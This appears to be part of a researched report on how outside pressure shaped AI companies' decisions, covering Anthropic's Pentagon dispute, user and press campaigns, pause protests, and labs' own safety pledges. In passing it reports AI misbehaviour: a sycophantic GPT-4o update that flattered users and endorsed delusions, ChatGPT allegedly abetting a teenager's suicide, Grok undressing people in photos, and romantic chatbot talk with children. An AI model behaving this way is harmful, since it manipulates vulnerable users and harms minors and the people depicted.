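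Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael nonetheless emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract the following morning, writing, "I think we are very close here."

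### What OpenAI, Google and their employees did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said that the agreement reflected human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had described "safety theater". His opinion isn't neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the business, but the two companies' positions did differ. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands, whereas Anthropic insisted on prohibitions of its own. Google later made its own arrangement with the Department. Both OpenAI and Google had earlier relaxed their bans on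 military use. Some ChatGPT users protested against OpenAI's contract.

Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. Anthropic did have less bargaining power because a competitor was ready to replace it. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same prohibitions, Hegseth would have had to accept limits or do without the leading American models.

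The letter did not keep the companies united. Its signatories were employees rather than outsiders, and they could have resigned, but signing a letter did their employers no harm. Some went further in March and filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two laws

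Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Hegseth had unlawfully used section 3252, a law on the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a military system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its only justification was Michael's four-page memo. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also noted that they had continued to seek the company's help after calling it a danger. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, in April.

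The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader because it covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic's training of each new version of Claude gave it enough influence over the model's behaviour. They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic had advocated AI regulation.

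The two rulings interpret the laws in compatible ways, and the appeals judges said they had no quarrel with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the rulings differ on why the government acted. The majority's view fits the meeting of 24 February, when Hegseth tied the penalty directly to the contract term. Lin's view better explains why the government then forbade its contractors from buying anything from Anthropic. A customer that merely disliked the terms could have stopped buying, and would have had little reason to restrict its contractors too.

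On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse, saying that the dispute raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

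The exclusion remains in force while Anthropic waits. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under the narrower law, but that is little help to Pentagon contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

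### How firm was Anthropic?

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that its leaders would accept a penalty to keep these two limits, because Hegseth had told them beforehand what the penalty would be. The company later told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Nine months after the refusal, it had not given way, but a refusal must hold for a year to count as lasting on the scale used here.

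Anthropic was more flexible than its public statement suggests. It had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Michael also says that in December 2025 its leaders offered exceptions to the remaining two if the Department called for permission each time. On 4 March, after the government had blacklisted the company, Amodei was still exchanging contract drafts with Michael. He was looking for wording both sides could sign, though none of this means he was ready to drop the limits.

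The refusal is also a poor basis for predicting whether Anthropic would stop developing a model if safety required it. In the same month, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the implied promise to pause. Anthropic lost a customer and some related business by refusing the Pentagon, and it had a great deal of trouble as a result. Its executives evidently think that losing its place among the leading developers, which a pause might cause, would be worse.

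The refusal kept Anthropic's products out of surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Whether the refusal protected the public depends on the terms and enforcement of those suppliers' contracts, and on whether existing law is as adequate as Parnell implied.

### Why OpenAI gave way and Anthropic did not

Leaders facing a threat have to weigh the consequences of refusing against those of giving in. If OpenAI had refused the attorneys general's demands, it could have lost its restructuring or spent years in court, at a time when it said it needed hundreds of billions of dollars. The concessions they asked for were fairly small. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in nominal control and accepted outside supervision of its safety decisions, but still got ordinary shares without a profit cap.

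Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon's request contradicted the purpose for which they had founded the company. They may also have feared losing staff and customers who had believed them. The Pentagon's purchases were valuable but a limited part of Anthropic's business. Hegseth tried to enlarge the threat by also barring military contractors from buying anything from the company. Lin called that ban illegal and baseless. If it had survived, Anthropic might have been unable to afford to refuse.

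Outside argument played a different role in each dispute. The officials reviewing OpenAI had a legal duty to protect its mission, so critics could show them which terms would do so. Anthropic's supporters had no such officials to persuade inside the Department, so they turned to the courts, where former military officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations and Catholic theologians filed briefs. But judges could decide only whether the government had punished Anthropic lawfully. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its own AI supplier, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would not have to accept a ban on mass surveillance. Congress could impose one, and critics could try to persuade its members to do so.

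In the meantime, the appeals ruling gives the Pentagon more leverage over other developers, because one that seeks a limit like Anthropic's in a military contract could now lose far more than the contract. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was never meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

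## When did users, the press and protesters get a decision changed?

Users, journalists and protesters got a developer to change course within a week several times, even though they had no power like the attorneys general's to block OpenAI's restructuring or the Pentagon's to blacklist Anthropic. Almost all of these reversals concerned something the company could undo alone and at little expense, such as a software update or a contract clause. People who marched or fasted to slow AI development got at most a sympathetic remark.

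### Twelve cases

The table measures time from the day a complaint became public or, for a product, from the day the company released or changed it. It includes these twelve cases because they drew enough attention to leave a dated record. A company that ignored thousands of complaints about a minor feature would not appear, so the table cannot show how often complaints succeed.

| Start | Objection or demand | Response | Time to response | Did it last? |
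|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini drew historical people inaccurately | Google paused all images of people | Days | Until late August 2024, when Google relaunched the feature with a new image model |
| 17 May 2024 | OpenAI's exit terms silenced former staff | Altman apologised; OpenAI dropped the terms | 1 day; about 6 for the release of former staff | No known return |
| 4 June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter on protecting staff who raise concerns | OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns | About 4 months | Met only part of the demand |
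| 25 April 2025 | A GPT-4o update flattered users | OpenAI withdrew the update | 3 days | Yes |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Altman promised it back to subscribers | 1 day | Until 13 February 2026 |
| 26 August 2025 | Parents sued after their son's suicide | OpenAI added parental controls | 7 days to announce, 34 to launch | OpenAI extended them in January 2026 |
| 30 September 2025 | Sora copied studios' characters | Altman promised rights holders more control | 3 days | OpenAI later closed the app |
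| Around 1 January 2026 | Grok undressed people in photographs | xAI restricted, then blocked, such edits | About 2 weeks | Only in part |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | OpenAI added limits on surveillance | 3 days | Outsiders cannot check |
| 1 September 2025 | Hunger strike asking Anthropic to stop | No public reply in the first two weeks | None | None |
| 5 September 2025 | Hunger strike asking DeepMind to stop if others did | Hassabis gave a favourable answer to a similar question | More than 4 months | No formal promise |
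| March 2026 onwards | Marches asking all leaders for the same promise | No direct reply by mid-July | None | None |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Vox valued at probably millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his shares so that he could speak freely, while Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, signed only to keep his.

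Altman apologised a day after the report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that the provision should not have existed. He was "genuinely embarrassed", according to IT Brew (2024). Within about a week OpenAI was contacting former employees to release them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. On 24 May Hilton publicly described his agreement, although its secrecy clause had forbidden this.

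The change came immediately after the complaint and matched it almost exactly. Altman said his staff had already spent about a month correcting the exit paperwork, which, if true, would weaken the case that press coverage caused the change. But Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' shares. The general release of former staff came after that second report, so journalists probably determined at least its speed and breadth.

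OpenAI's employees also put pressure on the company. Shares make up much of their pay, and most of them apparently did not know that OpenAI could cancel those shares until the press reported it. The news caused an uproar inside the company, which then had to calm its staff. Employees had leverage that Vox's readers lacked, because an angry researcher can leave for a competitor.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, after a critic raised the matter on the forum LessWrong, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some departing employees had signed agreements not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The complaint was easy to satisfy, and Anthropic answered it within days.

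### The "Right to Warn" letter

Eighteen days after the Vox report, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

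1. no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no retaliation for such criticism;
2. an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. a culture that lets staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

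OpenAI had just conceded most of the first principle. It replied to the letter by agreeing that debate was important and pointing to its existing channels, including an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published a policy that tells staff how to raise concerns internally and confirms their right to approach government agencies. No frontier developer accepted the fourth principle, which would have let employees publish a company's secrets once they judged that it had failed to listen.

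OpenAI therefore responded to the letter with a written policy, the second step on the scale of response, on the points where it had the least to lose. It had another reason to write one, since whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July that its agreements broke federal rules. Legislators went further than the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, but does not give them a general right to go to the press.

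### Product changes that users disliked

In February 2024 people on social media noticed that Google's Gemini was drawing historical groups such as Vikings as people of colour and refusing some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of any people. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the results unacceptable in an internal memo, and Alphabet's share price fell by 4.4 percent. The feature stayed off for six months while rivals kept offering image generators, which made this one of the more expensive product reversals in the table.

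OpenAI reversed a decision much more quickly in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model too eager to please, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that the model endorsed delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025).

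OpenAI's own tests had not stopped the release. Trial users had liked the update, and the company had overruled a few expert testers who found its behaviour slightly off. The outside complaints supported an objection that some people inside had already made. They also outweighed the trial users' approval, a measure that OpenAI trusted even though people may rate a model highly because it flatters them. The company promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking future launches. That promise, if kept, could matter more than the withdrawal.

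In August 2025 users instead pressed OpenAI to bring back a warmer model. The company had released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others missed its manner or had become attached to it. Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could have it back, and the company restored it within the week. Many critics thought even the corrected GPT-4o was too agreeable, so its return was arguably a setback for people worried about emotional dependence on chatbots.

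The same users failed when they tried again. In late January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Devoted users petitioned and protested, but the company went ahead on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. By then it also faced several lawsuits over people's conversations with GPT-4o. Users were asking for the same thing as before, and the model was no harder to keep. The main differences were that fewer customers cared and that satisfying them carried more legal risk.

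### Studios and parents could sue

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Users immediately filled it with well-known cartoon and film characters, because the company had left it to copyright owners to object. On 3 October Altman wrote on his blog that rights holders would get finer control over how people used their characters, under a system closer to asking permission first. Hollywood's main trade body, the Motion Picture Association, didn't publicly demand action until 6 October, so its statement can't have prompted the promise, though private complaints from studios may have.

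Studios had stronger means of pressure than publicity. Disney and Universal had sued the image company Midjourney over copyright that June, and OpenAI could expect the same. OpenAI also wanted to do business with the studios, and in December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora. A company hoping for a licence gives up little by promising to respect copyright. The arrangement had little time to be tested, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app.

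On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to keep his plans secret and had given him information about methods. OpenAI later denied responsibility for his death. A week after the suit, the company announced parental controls, which it introduced on 29 September. Parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

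The lawsuit seems to have set the timetable, but it was one of several pressures. In the same weeks the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others to explain how their chatbots affected children, and bereaved parents testified to a Senate committee. The controls took over a month partly because engineers had to build them, whereas a company can withdraw an update by restoring an earlier version.

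A reporter got Meta to change a policy without a lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them and before the story was published. Two weeks after publication, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing self-harm or suicide with them. By then a senator had opened an investigation, so the deletion is better evidence of the reporter's influence than the later changes.

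### Grok's images and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Around New Year 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. xAI could have switched the feature off in an hour, but Musk instead accused governments that complained of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

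By that time Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, which can impose large fines, had opened a formal investigation. Governments had already complained before the partial restriction, so publicity alone did not produce it, and the broader restriction came only after governments had gone beyond complaining. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in February, after the broader restriction, still obtained sexualised images of people even after telling it that those people did not consent.

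OpenAI gave way faster over its Pentagon contract, announced on 27 February 2026, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Many users thought OpenAI was taking advantage of a competitor's principles. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day, and Anthropic's Claude topped Apple's free app chart. On 2 March Altman conceded the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said the two sides would add a sentence to the contract stating that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

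Users had a good claim to credit for this change, which came three days after the announcement and addressed the surveillance they had objected to. But OpenAI's employees were also protesting, and the Pentagon had to agree, which was easy because it already said that such surveillance was illegal. OpenAI kept the contract. The word "intentionally" may leave room for the military to collect Americans' data incidentally, and nobody outside the government and the company can see how the clause works in practice.

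### What the quick reversals had in common

Six of the nine changes companies made began in less than a week, if a public promise counts as a beginning. They were Google's pause, the end of the exit agreements, the withdrawal of the flattering update, the return of GPT-4o, the promise to rights holders and the amendment to the Pentagon contract. In each case, the company could act alone or with one willing partner, and could reverse the decision later. Each complaint also threatened something the company valued, such as subscribers, staff, or the goodwill of studios it hoped to license from.

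This supports the idea that the decisions companies reverse quickly are easy to undo and threaten revenue or reputation. The support is weaker than it looks, because the sample was almost bound to show both features. Most decisions about a chatbot are easy to undo, and newspapers would hardly have covered a case that damaged nobody's reputation. A fair test would need a list of decisions that were easy to undo but that companies refused to reverse despite complaints, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

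GPT-4o's return and its retirement allow a better comparison because they involved the same model, company and kind of complaint. OpenAI yielded only when many paying customers were upset. Grok fits the theory poorly, because the feature was easy to disable and the damage to xAI's reputation was severe, yet the company took two weeks and retreated only partway. Ease of reversal seems to make a quick response possible but not necessarily likely. Musk has often treated public criticism as a reason to hold out, and he owned both the chatbot and the network where people were complaining.

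In the boycott research discussed earlier, King found that press coverage and a recent fall in reputation predicted concessions better than lost sales did. OpenAI's quick apologies over its exit terms fit that finding, since few customers knew or cared about an employment contract. The GPT-4o and Pentagon episodes suggest that sales matter more for a company whose customers can switch to a rival's app in minutes.

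### Protests against the pace of development

The protest group PauseAI wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The group, which later organised the British parliamentarians' letter to Google, began in Utrecht in May 2023 when Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to campaign. Its members first demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month, then at the Bletchley summit in November. In February 2024 they gathered outside OpenAI, partly because it had dropped its ban on military uses, but OpenAI did not restore the ban.

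On 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul AI summit, PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries. Joep Meindertsma, the group's founder, said the people attending the summit were the only ones with the power to stop the race. Companies at the summit promised safety frameworks of a kind METR and Anthropic had already designed, but the summit produced no pause. Nothing in the Seoul text suggests that the protesters influenced it.

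In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September and took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists his demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiation, and that Amodei explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later the company had not publicly responded.

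Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. In an open letter quoted in Dazed (2025), he asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies in the West and China" did the same. Trazzi fainted and, on the advice of two doctors, stopped after about a week. Sheremet and Reichstadter continued their strikes.

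He asked Hassabis to commit to stopping if others did, which answered the usual objection to stopping alone. Hassabis could have agreed in one sentence without cancelling a single training run, so DeepMind's silence at the time is harder to explain by the difficulty of agreeing. But a leader who makes such a promise invites questions about what would count as others stopping and whether he has tried to bring it about. Google's investors would also have learned from the promise that the company was prepared to give up its most important line of work.

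Some people who shared Trazzi's fears thought he was asking for the wrong thing. One critic argued at the time that the major companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so the promise would only announce a position. The critic thought it would be better to make the companies ask the government to stop everybody. One man could grant Trazzi's demand, which was a practical advantage, but it would have slowed nothing unless several others joined in.

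### Hassabis's answer at Davos

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces Robert Wright's newsletter on the exchange. He then described his old hope that scientists would collaborate on the last steps towards AGI in an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

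Wright thought this was easy to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. The organizers of the next march were more generous, announcing that Hassabis had taken the first step and that it was now the turn of Musk, Altman and Amodei.

Hassabis's answer comes close to what Trazzi had requested, but he gave it to a journalist more than four months after the strike, and he had favoured international collaboration for years. He also said only that he would advocate a pause under those conditions, and did not promise that DeepMind would stop. The strike may have helped to get people discussing the question, but it is unlikely to have changed what he believed.

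When Hassabis said at Davos that a slightly slower pace might be good, Amodei answered, "I would prefer that," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Both remarks are statements, the first step on the scale, and both men made a slower pace depend on other people's choices.

### From chief executives to governments

Trazzi turned his demand into a movement, Stop the AI Race. On 21 March 2026 nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's office to OpenAI and then xAI. On 11 July about 400 walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). The group's single demand, posted on its website, was that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The organisers wanted independent auditors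 to check whether the others had stopped. Many marchers had other grievances, including rents, lost jobs and the environment, and some wanted all new training to end. The companies had not directly replied.

Later marches in San Francisco were smaller and had different targets. On 17 September, when Altman and Amodei were among the speakers at a large technology conference in the city, dozens of people walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local state of emergency over AI, and urged the companies' employees to resign. Trazzi pointed out that industry leaders had themselves asked the US government for regulation, without success.

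On 20 October about two dozen people rallied outside an OpenAI office as part of a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) identifies the organiser as Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August. The walkout mainly targeted Congress. Stop the AI Race returned on 14 November with about 150 people in San Francisco and simultaneous rallies in some twenty cities. By then, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, the marchers wanted Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, told AFP that people could not trust companies to guarantee their safety.

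The target changed partly because the leaders had already said much of what the marchers wanted to hear. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down, and Semafor reported that Hassabis wanted government oversight and possibly a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had also signed a petition for an international mechanism to control the pace of AI development. Given this and the summer's security incidents, a few hundred marchers are a poor explanation for anything the leaders said.

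The size of the marches probably mattered too. The largest San Francisco march, in July, drew about 400 people, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The people who forced the quick reversals were customers or employees, or could take the company to court. Most marchers had no such leverage, and many would have been glad to see the products disappear, so a threat to stop using them would have meant little.

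Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 drew protests. According to El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026), about thirty people gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where police arrested several, and roughly three times as many gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters. One group demanded a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. One protester asked colleagues not to trade the shares. Anthropic raised about $81 billion that week, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Now that the company is public, campaigners can also buy shares and try to raise their demands as shareholders.

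## Did companies keep the safety promises they wrote for themselves?

The marchers of 2026 wanted company leaders to make a new promise, but the companies had already written many of their own. These should be the easiest to keep, because each company chose the wording and could leave out anything it did not intend to do. Companies have generally done the testing and published the documents they promised, sometimes at considerable cost. They have been less reliable when a promise required them to set aside computing power or to stop.

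### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, and used the announcement to recruit researchers.

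Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike had fallen out with the company's leaders, but their accounts agree. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that contradict them. It could argue that other teams do similar research, or that the four years last until July 2027. Outsiders can't check either argument, because the company never explained what work would count or how it would measure the share.

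Changed circumstances do not excuse OpenAI either. It pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. That fixed amount became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips, so the promise became easier to keep each year.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

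In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) reports four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

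Critics tend to leave these conditions out. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sums up the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Having to admit an adjustment is a real constraint, and OpenAI is not known to have announced any adjustments. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the other conditions, and a careless competitor makes the third condition easier to meet. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one adds less to the total risk, so a company can nearly always argue that its release changes little.

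Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular use, and for leaving this off its list of changes. The omission looks worse than the competitor clause, which OpenAI at least explained.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. This time OpenAI said it was adding safeguards earlier in development and strengthening its monitoring.

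### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quoted the passage in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding security measures, such as protecting model weights from well-resourced states, are now in the second group. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

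Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

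In its policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. That is probably the most likely case, and the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

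Anthropic gave other reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but the tests, especially those for biological risk, were too ambiguous. It also said that federal action on safety had been slow and that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

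The new version appeared on the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes. The two events are probably unconnected. Hegseth wanted to change what the military could do with Claude, not what Anthropic could train. At least one goal in the roadmap that accompanied the policy is dated 19 February, five days before the ultimatum.

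Anthropic has since softened the retreat a little. In April it clarified that it might pause even where its commitments did not require it, and in version 3.4 of the policy it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. That gives outsiders little to hold it to. Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that he believed AI could be built safely and adding in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise applies whatever competitors do, but depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

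In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise. He still thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on and made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. The loss of trust matters for outside persuasion because researchers had spent years arguing for policies that bind a company in advance, and Anthropic, which had the strongest such policy, had shown that its leaders could rewrite it.

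### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold" further development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether" other developers did the same.

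Meta had also promised to stop development at its critical threshold, but its February 2025 framework applied that threshold only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that the threshold did not apply to its own.

Outside experts who graded Google DeepMind and Meta for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also backslid. They faulted Meta for narrowing the risks its framework covers and for giving its board no power over releases. METR's count in late 2025 included both companies among the eight with conditions for halting development. This is compatible with the experts' conclusions, because a company can keep a stopping procedure in its framework while reserving the right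 not to use it.

### The retreat from bans on military use

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. Two years later it agreed to a Pentagon contract allowing "all lawful use", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. Altman had contacted Emil Michael the day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

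Google adopted its ban under pressure. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The ban would have reached the top step on the scale of response if it had lasted, but Google removed both exclusions in February 2025, less than seven years later.

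Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Anthropic also began making exceptions for government customers in 2024. By 2026, according to the Index, all four companies had reversed earlier bans and were seeking defence partnerships.

Leaders can sincerely change their minds about working with a democratic government's armed forces, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and competition with China gave them reasons to. The bans on military use were also more a choice about customers than a promise about dangerous capabilities. But leaders changed their minds as defence contracts became available, so it is hard to tell how much was conviction and how much was commercial interest.

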